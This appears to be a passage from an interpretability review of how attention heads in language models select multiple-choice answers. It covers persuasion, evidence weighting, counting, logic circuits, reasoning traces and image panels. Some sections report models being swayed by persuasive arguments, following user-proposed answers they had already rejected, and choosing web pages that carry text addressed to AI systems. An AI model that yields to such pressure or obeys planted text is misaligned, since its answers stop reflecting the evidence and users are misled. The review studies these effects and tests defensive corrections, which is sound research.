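If persuasion works through the keys, adjusting the keys should reduce it. Sun and colleagues first checked whether the vectors the decision head uses to compute its keys still distinguish the right option from the one argued for. They trained linear classifiers on these vectors, using prompts where persuasion had succeeded. On new questions, the classifiers distinguished the two options' tokens with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

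A classifier could succeed just by detecting which option the passage discusses, because that is also the option being argued for. The classifier's success therefore doesn't establish that the model still represents the right answer after persuasion has changed its output.

They then trained a small correction for each decision head and left the rest of the model unchanged. If $h$ is the input from which the head makes a key, the corrected key is

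$$k = W_K h + B A^\top h$$

Here $A^\top$ extracts two numbers from $h$, and $B$ turns them into a correction to the key. The correction has rank two, so it depends on only two directions in $h$. It affects only the decision head's attention at the last token. Training rewarded the right answer and attention to the right option on prompts containing arguments, and penalised changes to the model's answers on clean prompts.

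| Model | Accuracy with arguments, before | After the correction | With the correction reversed | Clean answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 22.22% | 95.24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 36.64% | 95.74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 7.14% | 96.43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 14.81% | 95.24% |

Subtracting the correction instead of adding it made every model much easier to persuade. Applying the same training to random heads in the same layers changed accuracy by less than one point, so the improvement depends on which heads are trained.

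The correction also worked on types of appeal it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues trained versions of it on two of the three types and tested them on the third. Accuracy on the third type rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points, usually about as much as on the types used in training. The clearest shortfall was in Llama, where a correction trained without emotional appeals raised accuracy by 17 points on those appeals and 27 points on the others.

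In all of these tests, however, the passage argued for a wrong answer. A correction that lowered the key of whichever option the passage favoured would do well on them, and it would leave most clean answers alone because a clean prompt contains no argument. But it would also make the model reject good arguments. Tests on passages that argue for the right answer would show whether the tested correction restores the model's ability to judge arguments or only makes it reject them.

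The web-page task suggests that this worry is realistic. Sun and colleagues trained the correction in that task to steer the model away from the page that contained text addressed to AI systems.

| Model | Page with the added text chosen, before | After the correction | Ordinary choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 37% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 23% | 82% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 2% | 68% |
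| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 20% | 79% |

The manipulation became much less effective, but with a larger side effect, as OLMo changed almost a third of its choices on prompts with no added text. This is partly because Sun and colleagues used a looser standard, accepting corrections that kept 75 per cent of ordinary choices on validation prompts, compared with 90 per cent on the persuasion task. The training also penalised the page with the added text even when the model would have picked it anyway. A page can be the best source even with such text, so OLMo's 2 per cent rate of choosing these pages may well be too low.

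### When the right answer depends on later text

Several researchers have looked for a direction that marks an option as right. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) derives one from the difference between a model's internal vectors for a question followed by its right answer and for the same question followed by wrong ones. It then scores each candidate answer by how far its vector lies along this direction. A direction based on how the vectors change when any answer is appended was more consistent but worse at selecting the right answer, because it mostly captured the presence of an answer. Wong and colleagues' signal at the newlines may also be a correct-answer feature. Sun and colleagues' routing feature is similar, but it marks the option that the head will attend to, which is a wrong one after a successful argument.

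The causal mask limits what any such feature can do. Suppose the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors:

> A. Rock
> B. Scissors

Rock is the right answer in this prompt, but it would be wrong if option B were changed to Paper. The model processes the line "A. Rock" before it reaches option B, so the vector at the end of that line is the same in both prompts and cannot encode whether Rock is right.

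The model could still choose correctly by using the keys. Suppose Rock's routing feature is 1 in both prompts. The second line's features can depend on the first line, so earlier layers could give Scissors a 0 and Paper a 2. The highest number then marks the winning hand in each prompt, even though Rock's number is the same whether it wins or loses. Such a feature encodes how each option compares with the ones before it.

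Wong and colleagues found signs that models keep track of earlier options. The vectors at an option's label differed depending on whether the previous option was right, most clearly in the middle layers. The vectors for the first option, which has no option before it, also differed from the rest.

With three options, even this method can fail. Suppose the question asks for the odd one out:

> A. Cat
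> B. Carrot
> C. Dog

Suppose a prompt asks for the odd one out, and the first two options are Cat and Carrot. If option C is another animal, the answer is Carrot, but if option C is Potato, the answer is Cat. The numbers for Cat and Carrot are set before the model reaches option C, so their order is the same in both prompts, whatever number option C gets. Under the rank-one formula with a positive $g$, the head must therefore fail on one of the two prompts. The same problem arises if the question comes after the options. The numbers on Sydney's and Canberra's lines would be the same whether the model was then asked for Australia's capital or its largest city.

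These examples show that a correct-answer feature on option tokens cannot be the only way to answer multiple-choice questions. Models may still use one where it works. It works for most of Sun and colleagues' prompts because a factual question before the options usually lets the model evaluate each option by itself. On the web-page task, all four pages appear before the final list of choices, so each line of that list can reflect a comparison of all four pages.

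Ok and Lee provide evidence that smaller models depend heavily on the information in the option tokens' vectors. When the passage came after the options, accuracy was almost the same as with no passage. Replacing the option tokens' vectors with those from a run where the passage came first raised accuracy by 6.0 points, out of a gap of nearly 15 points between the two orders. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the gap, since the tokens they write can draw on both the options and the passage. When the option tokens lack evidence from the passage, these models seem to have no good substitute for it within a single step.

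### The key or the query

In Chinchilla's correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues found that the query specified the choice. They suspect that the keys at the labels stay the same whichever answer is right, and that the spread in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty. To illustrate with the vectors from the worked example, if the key at each label is one corner of the tetrahedron and the query is Canberra's corner, (−1, 1, −1), the dot product of query and key is 3 for C and −1 for each of the other letters. Changing the query to (1, 1, 1) selects A without changing any key. A rank-one formula with a positive $g$ could not do this, because fixed keys would always rank the letters in the same order.

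The two findings are compatible because the heads attend to different places. A label comes before its option's text, so its key cannot contain a rating of that text, and the query has to supply the choice. Such a rating can be in the key of the newline that follows the text. Chinchilla's content gatherers would be a fairer comparison, but the source of their queries is still unclear.

The position of the argument also matters. Sun and colleagues always placed it before the options, where it can change the options' keys. If it came after them, the vectors on the option lines would be the same with or without it, so only the query could change how the decision head divides its attention between the options. A query that only sets the sharpness of attention could not move the lead from Canberra to Sydney, so an argument placed there would either fail or work through something the rank-one formula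 leaves out. The order of the prompt therefore favours an explanation based on keys, and the evidence for the routing feature applies to prompts in that order.

Even for those prompts, the published experiments don't fully separate the two sides. Restoring a head's clean attention weights reverses changes in both keys and query. Patching the option tokens in an early layer can also affect the query, if another head carries the change to the last token before the decision layer. A direct test would split the change in each score, with primes for the persuaded run:

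$$q' \cdot k'_j - q \cdot k_j = q' \cdot (k'_j - k_j) + (q' - q) \cdot k_j$$

The term containing $k'_j - k_j$ is the changed key's contribution, and the term containing $q' - q$ is the changed query's. Removing one term at a time would show which redirects the head. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this for a different task, in which models report on concepts that researchers inserted into their activations. In every comparison, removing the key term changed the heads' attention more than removing the query term did. A similar result seems likely for persuasion, given how well the key correction works, but it hasn't been shown yet.

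The query can affect the choice in other settings. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, examines why models give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context. It traces the errors to a single refusal-related feature that acts on the query and keeps the relevant heads from attending to the right option. Steering against that feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

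Pressure that arrives after the model has answered may also work through a different mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared users who state which answer they believe with users who only ask "Are you sure?". Only four of the ten leading heads were the same in both cases. Some of the heads that mattered only for the vague challenge appeared to suppress the model's original answer rather than promote a particular alternative. This challenge names no option, and it comes too late to change the vectors of options listed in an earlier message.

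## What evidence integration would require, and where it has been looked for

In the persuasion experiments, a model's own knowledge supports one answer and a single passage supports another. If the answer switches, the model may have weighed the two, or the passage may have overridden the model's knowledge. Telling these apart requires several pieces of evidence that a researcher can vary one at a time. Evidence integration means combining several pieces of evidence, each with its own weight, into one judgement. The answer of a model that does this should depend on how many pieces there are, how reliable each one is and which side each supports.

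### Adding up the evidence

Probability theory gives a standard for comparison. For a hypothesis $H$, its negation $\bar H$ and pieces of evidence $e_1$ to $e_n$,

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\bar H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid H)}{P(e_i\mid \bar H)}$$

The left side is the log odds of $H$ after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the log odds before. Each fraction in the sum is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that item is if $H$ is true than if it is false. The formula assumes that the items are independent once we know whether $H$ is true. A report copied from an earlier one is not independent of it and adds no evidence.

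Suppose three sources report on whether a shop is open, and the odds are even beforehand. The first source is right 80 per cent of the time and reports it open, for a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The second is right two thirds of the time and agrees, for a ratio of 2. The third is right three quarters of the time and reports it closed, for a ratio of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 8 to 3 that the shop is open, or a probability of about 73 per cent. Adding their natural logarithms gives the same result as log odds, 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.10 = 0.98.

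This arithmetic suits a transformer because a softmax over two logits turns their difference into odds. A model would get the right probability if it added each report's log-likelihood ratio to the logit of "open". An attention head could do the same with its scores, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split.

Simpler rules often give the same answer, so a test needs cases where they disagree:

| Reports, with each source's reliability | Odds, open to closed | Probability of open | Answer from counting reports | Answer from the most reliable source |
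|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (80%), open (67%), closed (75%) | 8 to 3 | 73% | Open | Open |
| Open (80%), open (67%), closed (90%) | 8 to 9 | 47% | Open | Closed |
| Open (80%), closed (75%), closed (75%) | 4 to 9 | 31% | Closed | Open |

Counting gives the wrong answer in the second row, and following the strongest cue gives the wrong answer in the third. Counting gives the right answer when all sources are equally reliable, because every report then adds or subtracts the same amount. A counting task can therefore test whether a model adds up many items, but not whether it weights them differently.

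A model that retrieves the one sentence stating the answer has no evidence to weigh, and the same can be true when it needs two sentences. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) tested three models on questions that required facts from two passages. Removing either passage weakened the answer, but the final choice depended mainly on the passage that supplied the last fact. The first passage determined what the models had to find in the second, so they used the passages in sequence and did not have to weigh them against each other.

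### How models treat amount and reliability

Language models respond to both the amount of evidence and its reliability, but often too strongly or too weakly. When text, numbers and the output of external tools conflicted, the models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) followed the most recent evidence more consistently than statements about which source was reliable.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied the amount of evidence with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no view of the coin should predict heads with a probability of 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head should then raise the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The current prediction does not reveal how much evidence is behind it, so Li, Wu and colleagues gave nine open models some tosses, added 16 new ones, and measured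 how far the models' estimates moved. They fitted each estimate as

$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old tosses and $\kappa$ the share in the new ones. The old evidence is then worth $16a/S$ new tosses. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the result is 64.

The models' results ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed all 64 tosses, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the context, the results were between 58 and 67 for both kinds of prompt. The models could evidently use the amount of evidence once it was written in a convenient form.

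The same evidence also changes some models' odds more than others'. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis, one after another, and added up the changes in their log-odds. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the truth by about 2.7, and those that Claude Opus 5 gave by about 1.4.

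A model's existing view should count as evidence too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured its weight by giving models a proposed answer from a tool or a user. With $q$ for the model's probabilities before the proposal and $p$ for those after it, they compared the proposed answer $v$ with another answer $y$:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + t$$

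Here $t$ is the push from the proposal and $w$ is the weight of the earlier view. For an ideal observer, $w$ is 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a model that began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its own answer would treat those odds as about 2.4 to 1.

Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check proposed answers in a separate trial. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer in this check still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when it was proposed to them. The models could produce evidence against the proposal, but that evidence barely affected their decision. Interventions inside the models showed the proposal influencing the answer at 79 per cent of the network's depth in Llama and 81 per cent in Qwen, later than Sun and colleagues' decision heads.

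*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also points to late layers. When one of the worked examples in a prompt contradicted the others, support for both the right and the wrong rule appeared at the same late stage. But that was also when the rules became readable as output words, so the model could have compared them earlier in another form.

### Counting letters

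Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested the adding-up part of evidence integration on its own. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. If $x_i$ is +1 for the first target letter, −1 for the second and 0 for anything else, the right answer depends only on the sign of $\sum_i x_i$, so every letter should count equally.

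After the last letter, each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Xue and colleagues scored the answers by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right letter. Lower scores are better, and an even guess scores 0.69. Direct answers scored worse than guessing except when the lead was six or eight letters out of 40. Longer series were harder, even though their leads were larger. The models may still have used the letters, because a few confident mistakes can make the average worse than guessing.

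To find out which letters mattered, Xue and colleagues fitted the model's final preference $y$ as a weighted sum:

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Psychologists call the set of weights $w_i$ an integration kernel. In direct answers, the weights were small for the first letters, near zero through the middle and large at the end, so the last few letters largely determined the answer. With reasoning, the weights were almost equal and the score improved.

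In four of the models, Xue and colleagues also recorded where the final token attended. With or without reasoning, its attention to the letters went mostly to the first and last ones. In the reasoning texts they examined, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, and the final token attended partly to those counts. A head that reads a written count doesn't need to add up the letters itself, so its attention to the original letters is a poor guide to how the model weighed them.

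Sun and colleagues' models gave a letter without reasoning first, so the direct answers are the better comparison. These answers suggest that models of this kind struggle to add up many items before they start writing. But Xue and colleagues changed nothing inside the models and did not check the activations for a running count. Reasoning may create a missing count, which Xue and colleagues think is more likely, or it may give the model access to one it already had. The models they tested use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest systems may do better.

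Over ten games of 20 letters within a conversation, with feedback on whether each answer was right, the models became more confident and less accurate, and the last letter influenced their answers even more.

### Heads that respond to counts

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did intervene inside a model. They gave Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, followed by 50 copies of A. Each prompt then asked the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the difference between the two words' logits changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

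They then searched for small sets of heads that passed two tests. Setting the heads' outputs at the last token to zero should remove the count effect, and replacing those outputs with averages from the other count should reproduce it. They repeated the search for four orderings of the symbols:

| Order of the symbols | Heads in the set | Count effect removed | Removed by random heads in the same layers |
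|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% | 2% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 66% | 4% |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% | 6% |
| Random | About 7 | 87% | 7% |

The sets of heads also worked for counts not used in the search. However, they responded to the order of the symbols as well as the counts. Rearranging the symbols without changing how many there were of each moved the logit difference by 0.3 to 1.8, and the selected heads accounted for much of that change too.

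Li, Khargonekar and Shen also tested attention and content separately on representative heads. In three of the four orderings, changing what the head read scored 0.85 to 0.92 at reproducing the effect, where 1 is a perfect match, while changing where it attended scored only 0.12 to 0.35. In Sun and colleagues' decision heads, by contrast, most of persuasion's effect comes through attention.

This result has two possible explanations. Earlier layers may have counted the symbols and stored the total where the head can read it, or the head may do the counting itself by averaging. If it attends equally to all 200 symbols, its output is one quarter B's value vector and three quarters C's when there are 50 Bs, and the reverse when there are 150. The output then contains the proportion of Bs, even though the head's attention never changes and its OV circuit only copies. A head can therefore add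 up evidence by copying from many positions at once. Decision heads copy mainly from one option, so averaging would not explain how they choose.

The next test used ordinary language. Each prompt contained 16 reports about one of two opposite states, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Every prompt had the same number of each state word and the same number of negations, so the model could not succeed by counting words. Li, Khargonekar and Shen also asked each question in reverse, to catch a model that always answered "yes".

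When 12 reports supported one state and four supported the other, Pythia was right 77.2 per cent of the time. Switching off eight heads selected using only the symbol prompts, this time with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers. Switching off eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. In a larger version of the experiment, switching off heads found with symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

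Some heads therefore affect both tasks, but what they contribute is unclear. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li, Khargonekar and Shen point out that the shared heads might only help write that answer.

Pythia's accuracy is weak evidence that it combined the reports. A model that picked one report at random and followed it would be right 75 per cent of the time on a split of 12 to 4, and 62.5 per cent on a split of 10 to 6. Pythia scored 77.2 and 64.6 per cent on the same splits. When all 16 reports agreed, it reached only 86.1 per cent. Its preference rose with the number of supporting reports, but Li, Khargonekar and Shen caution that this does not prove that every report contributed.

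### Learning the weights

Neither the letters nor the reports varied in reliability. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) came closer to the full definition of evidence integration, although it used tiny models trained only for its task. Each model had two layers with four heads each. It received 32 lists of 16 numbers, each list labelled as one of two classes, and had to classify a new list.

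In one task the two classes had different averages, $k + \mu$ and $k - \mu$, and both $k$ and $\mu$ changed from prompt to prompt. The log-likelihood ratio for a new list $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = 2\sum_{j=1}^{16} \mu_j\,(x_j - k_j)$$

Each of the 16 numbers is a piece of evidence with its own weight, $\mu_j$, and can point either way. If there were only two numbers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and deviations from $k$ of +1 and −1, the sum would be 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1. The model has to infer the weights from the examples.

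The trained models were right 78.3 per cent of the time. A classifier that knew $k$ and $\mu$ exactly scored 84.6 per cent, and Chaudhry and Gadkari take the gap as a sign that the models only approximate the best rule. But most of the gap may be unavoidable, because estimating 16 weights from 32 noisy examples introduces errors. A rough calculation puts the best achievable accuracy at about 79 per cent. However, models that received more examples did no better, whereas an ideal learner would have improved.

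In the other task, the classes had the same average but different spreads, so the evidence was in the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list. The models scored 83.0 per cent, against 84.0 for a classifier that knew the spreads. Their outputs ranked the lists almost exactly as the true likelihood ratio did (rank correlation 0.98).

In variations on the first task, removing all information about the order of the examples made no difference, as it should. The language models, by contrast, favored recent letters. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance. So did fixing the query and key matrices at their random starting values, which suggests that the models needed learned attention to use the examples.

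The learned rule was also fragile. When $k$ varied three times as widely as in training, accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent. Models trained with a fifth of the example labels flipped reached 53.3 per cent, barely above chance, so they did not learn to cope with unreliable examples.

Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that in the first task, the first layer's heads each add a partial judgement to the total, like voters. Their evidence is the directions in which the heads write and how early the decision becomes readable, and they acknowledge that it is only correlational. Their models also have no causal mask. The experiments show that attention layers can learn to weigh evidence when training requires it, but a language model trained on ordinary text may not have learned to do so.

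### Decision heads and justified changes

Sun and colleagues used real evidence to test whether decision heads matter only when a model is misled. They used BBQ, a collection of questions designed to detect social bias. The questions come in pairs with the same three options: two people or groups, and an option for when the answer cannot be determined. The first version's context leaves the question open, and the second version adds information that settles it. In an invented example, the first version might describe Maria and Tom waiting at a clinic, with the question of who had missed an appointment. The second would add that Tom had come on the wrong day.

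For each model, Sun and colleagues selected 500 pairs on which it chose "cannot be determined" without the added information and the right person or group with it. This required testing 581 pairs for Gemma and 1,776 for OLMo. They then patched one head at a time from the version with the added information into the version without it. Doing this for every head and every pair took nearly two million swaps. They counted a decision as restored if the model switched to the option that the added information supported.

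| Head | Rank among all heads | Gain in the supported option's probability, in percentage points | Decisions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | 1 | 41.0 | 44.6% |
| Gemma L29H11 | 1 | 47.3 | 47.4% |
| OLMo L18H18 | 1 | 44.1 | 61.0% |
| OLMo L18H19 | 2 | 30.5 | 40.4% |
| Qwen L24H29 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.0% |
| Qwen L24H31 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4% |

All of these except L18H18 are decision heads from the persuasion experiments. In Llama and Gemma, the head with the largest effect on persuasion also has the largest effect here, and it alone restores almost half of the decisions. OLMo's decision head has the second-largest effect, after a neighbouring head in the same layer.

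Qwen's low figures partly reflect how strongly it prefers "cannot be determined" when information is missing. On average, the supported option starts 22.8 logits behind. Swapping L24H29 cuts that gap to 11.5 logits, which still leaves the option with only about one chance in 100,000. The figures may also understate what Qwen's two decision heads can do together, because Sun and colleagues swapped them one at a time. Swapping L24H31 narrows the gap by 8.7 logits, so if the two effects added up, the average gap would shrink to about 3 logits and many more decisions would probably change.

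The same heads thus transmit both justified and unjustified changes of answer. They seem to be part of the ordinary way context affects which option the model chooses, as Sun and colleagues also conclude, rather than a defect that only persuasion exposes. So switching off a decision head to protect a model from bad arguments could also make it less responsive to good evidence.

The test does not show that earlier layers weighed several pieces of evidence. The added information determines the answer, so a model can succeed by finding the one relevant statement. Nothing in the context supports the other person or group, no source is more reliable than another, and Sun and colleagues did not vary the number of relevant statements. As in the persuasion experiments, the swapped output also includes whatever the earlier layers computed, so weighing evidence and searching for one statement could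 produce the same results.

A researcher could use the three reports about the shop to distinguish these cases. They would place the reports before the options "open" and "closed", then record the routing feature on each option's line while adding, removing and reordering reports. If earlier layers integrate the evidence, adding the first, second and third reports should change the difference between the two options in proportion to 1.39, 0.69 and −1.10. The difference should not depend on the order of the reports, and it should shrink when the prompt describes the supporting sources as less reliable. If the difference instead tracked the last report, or the number of times each option was mentioned, that would suggest a cruder rule.

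## Whether the same division of labour appears in other tasks

In Sun and colleagues' account, earlier layers determine which option to choose, and the decision heads select it and copy its identity. This division of labour might be common in language models, or it might be specific to multiple-choice questions. Researchers have looked for something similar in logic problems, written reasoning, image search and medical coding.

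### A circuit for a small logic problem

*A Implies B* (2024) traces how Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B solve problems such as this one:

> Rules: P or Q implies R. S implies T.
> Facts: P is true. Q is false. S is true.
> Question: what is the truth value of R?

After a few solved examples, the models answer with a short proof that starts from the relevant fact, here "P is true". To get even the first token right, a model must find the rule that ends in R, look up P and Q, and pick the one that proves R. Mistral writes a correct proof for about 70 per cent of these "or" problems and Gemma 2 9B for about 83 per cent, and their mistakes always begin at the first token. If the question is about T instead, the first token should be "S", so swapping activations between runs on the two questions shows which components respond to the question.

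In Gemma 2 9B, the swaps identify 13 heads in four groups, which act one after another.

**Rule-locating heads** act at the variable in the question. When the question asks about R, the strongest of them, L19H11, puts over 85 per cent of its attention on the R that ends the first rule. The researchers also reversed the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and swapped in only the keys from the reordered rules. The model then favoured the right answer less, as expected if these heads were now attending to the wrong rule.

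Mover heads act at the colon after "Answer", the last token of the prompt. They attend mostly to whichever variable is in the question. Swapping their values changes the answer, but swapping their queries or keys does not, so they seem to carry the output of the rule-locating heads to the last token.

**Fact-processing heads** attend from the last token to the facts. L26H12 puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the relevant fact. To test these heads in Mistral, the researchers exchanged the truth values of P and Q, so that the proof should start with Q. Only one set of keys in the facts had much effect when swapped, moving the answer about a third of the way to Q. Four heads share that set, and two of them are fact-processing heads.

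**Decision heads** attend from the last token to the variable the model is about to write. L30H9 puts about 80 per cent of its attention there. In the experiment with exchanged truth values, swapping the keys of Mistral's decision heads did little, but swapping the query of one, L19H8, moved the answer 28 per cent of the way to the other answer. The choice therefore reaches these heads through the query, after the fact-processing heads have acted.

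The causal mask makes some of this unavoidable. The question comes after the rules and facts, so the keys for the rules and facts are the same whichever variable it asks about. The "P" in "P is true" also comes before "true", so its key cannot reflect that P is true. As in the persuasion prompts, a late head uses a choice made by earlier components, but here the order of the prompt favours carrying that choice in the query rather than the key.

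The researchers also tested whether the four groups are enough on their own. They ran the model on one question while freezing all heads outside these groups at their outputs from the other question. In the table, 1 is the model's normal preference for the right answer and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other question's answer.

| Heads free to respond to the question | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
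|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each group of heads is needed, though freezing the fact-processing heads does the least damage. This is perhaps because the test compares P with S, and knowing which rule applies is enough to exclude S. As usual with patching, the frozen heads can still supply any information that does not depend on the question, and the MLPs were never frozen.

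This is good evidence that the selection happens in stages. The evidence for copying is weaker, because the experiments focus on where heads attend. None of them changes the content a decision head reads and checks whether its output changes to match.

The stages are also less separate in the largest model. In Gemma 2 27B, which the researchers studied less thoroughly, some fact-processing heads affect the output directly rather than through the decision heads. Two other heads attend to the words "and" and "or" and respond when one replaces the other. A three-layer model trained only on these problems solved them all, but its stages were not as clearly separated. Its second layer had already built a partial answer, which the third refined. A transformer can therefore learn the task without dividing it up this way, even though all three language models did.

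### When the model writes out its steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results in its text and read them later. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the heads involved. They gave Llama 2 7B facts about invented creatures, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Tumpuses are bright", and asked whether Max, a lempus, is bright. They divided the written solution into ten steps of three kinds: deciding which statement to use next, copying a statement, and inferring a new one.

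One might expect each kind of step to have its own heads, but the three sets overlapped heavily. The heads selected for inference worked well on all ten steps. The model needed about 400 of its 1,024 heads to keep 90 per cent of its accuracy, far more than the handful in the logic circuit. (The "decision-making" heads here choose the next statement of a proof, so they share little more than a name with Sun and colleagues' decision heads.)

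Dutta and colleagues did find a division by depth. In the first half of the model, heads moved information between the names of related creatures. Heads that wrote the answer to a step appeared only from about layer 16 of 32. These heads collected the answer along parallel routes, some from the question and some from the text the model had already written. That text mattered most for the inference steps. This division roughly fits the pattern of computing first and copying later. But they traced the routes by following attention and translating intermediate vectors into words, so the evidence for the routes is mostly correlational.

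Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These models write a long reasoning trace and then a separate answer. As the model writes its answer, some heads in the middle layers attend to the trace in order, from the beginning onward. They often stop near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model starts checking its solution or trying another. Few of these heads are among the models' strongest induction heads.

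Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the trace by using pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They swapped the residual stream at the number the trace gave as its conclusion, which moved the final answer up to about halfway from one number to the other. In early layers the swap worked at the number in the trace, and from the middle layers on it worked at the last token before the answer. Attention heads in the middle layers must therefore carry the number from the trace to that last token. The heads that follow the trace are in about those layers, but Zhang and colleagues did not patch them individually.

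This experiment shows a model reading back a conclusion it has already written. It gives little evidence about whether the earlier steps of the trace produced that conclusion.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to transfer the benefit of written steps into a run without them. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 32 arithmetic word problems. They saved each head's output at every token of a written solution, then inserted these outputs into a run that answered directly, just before it gave the number.

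Inserting one head's output at a time had no meaningful effect. Inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads together moved the direct answer substantially towards the answer with written steps. Outputs from a different problem also helped, though less, so part of what the heads carried was not specific to the numbers in the problem. Setting the same heads to zero gave these accuracies, in per cent:

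| Heads set to zero | With written steps | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Heads selected by patching | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Heads selected by their response to random activations | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Heads chosen at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

The fall from 65.6 per cent to zero is striking, but the third row is a reason for caution. Accuracy fell nearly as far for heads selected only because they react strongly to noise, and with 32 problems the difference between 0 and 12.5 per cent is four answers. Some failures also had little to do with arithmetic. For instance, the model omitted the phrase that introduces its answer, or confused the solved example with the new problem. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning along with several other functions.

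Models show no sign of using a single head like L17H24 for written arithmetic. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice prompt contains every possible answer, so one head can pick the answer by attending to the right position. A word problem usually doesn't contain its answer, so a model that hasn't written any steps has no answer to copy.

### Finding a panel in an image

Making a choice and reading it out are most clearly separate in a model that takes images as well as text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as which letter is inside the star. They swapped activations between runs with different images and questions, arranging each pair of runs so that every kind of information a swap might carry would lead to a different letter.

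Suppose the model is asked for a heart in one run and a star in the other. The heart is in panel 2 and the star is in panel 5. If a swap from the heart run carries the request, the star run will give the letter inside the heart in its own image. If it carries the location, the star run will give the letter in panel 2 of its own image. If it carries the finished answer, the star run will give the letter from the heart run's image.

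Sixteen "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 act at the name of the shape in the question. Swapping their outputs transferred the location in 86 per cent of cases. Swapping the queries of the eight heads with the most influential queries transferred the request in 81 per cent. Giving the eight heads with the most influential keys the other image's keys transferred its layout in 83 per cent. Most of these heads are also binding heads. The query therefore represents what to look for, the keys represent what is in each panel, and attention itself computes the match by taking their product.

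Another 16 heads relay the location to the last token, where 32 "gaze heads" use it to attend to the panel and copy its letter. Swapping in the gaze heads' queries from the other run made the model read the panel at that run's location in 74 per cent of cases. Keeping their attention unchanged but swapping in the other image's values made the model give that image's letter in 94 per cent of cases. Together, these two swaps test copying more fully than Sun and colleagues' attention swap alone.

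The gaze heads copy a concept, though, rather than a finished word. Gandikota and colleagues asked the model about coloured shapes in four languages and swapped the gaze heads' outputs between languages and images. The model usually named the other image's shape, but always in the language of its own question. A different set of heads supplied the language.

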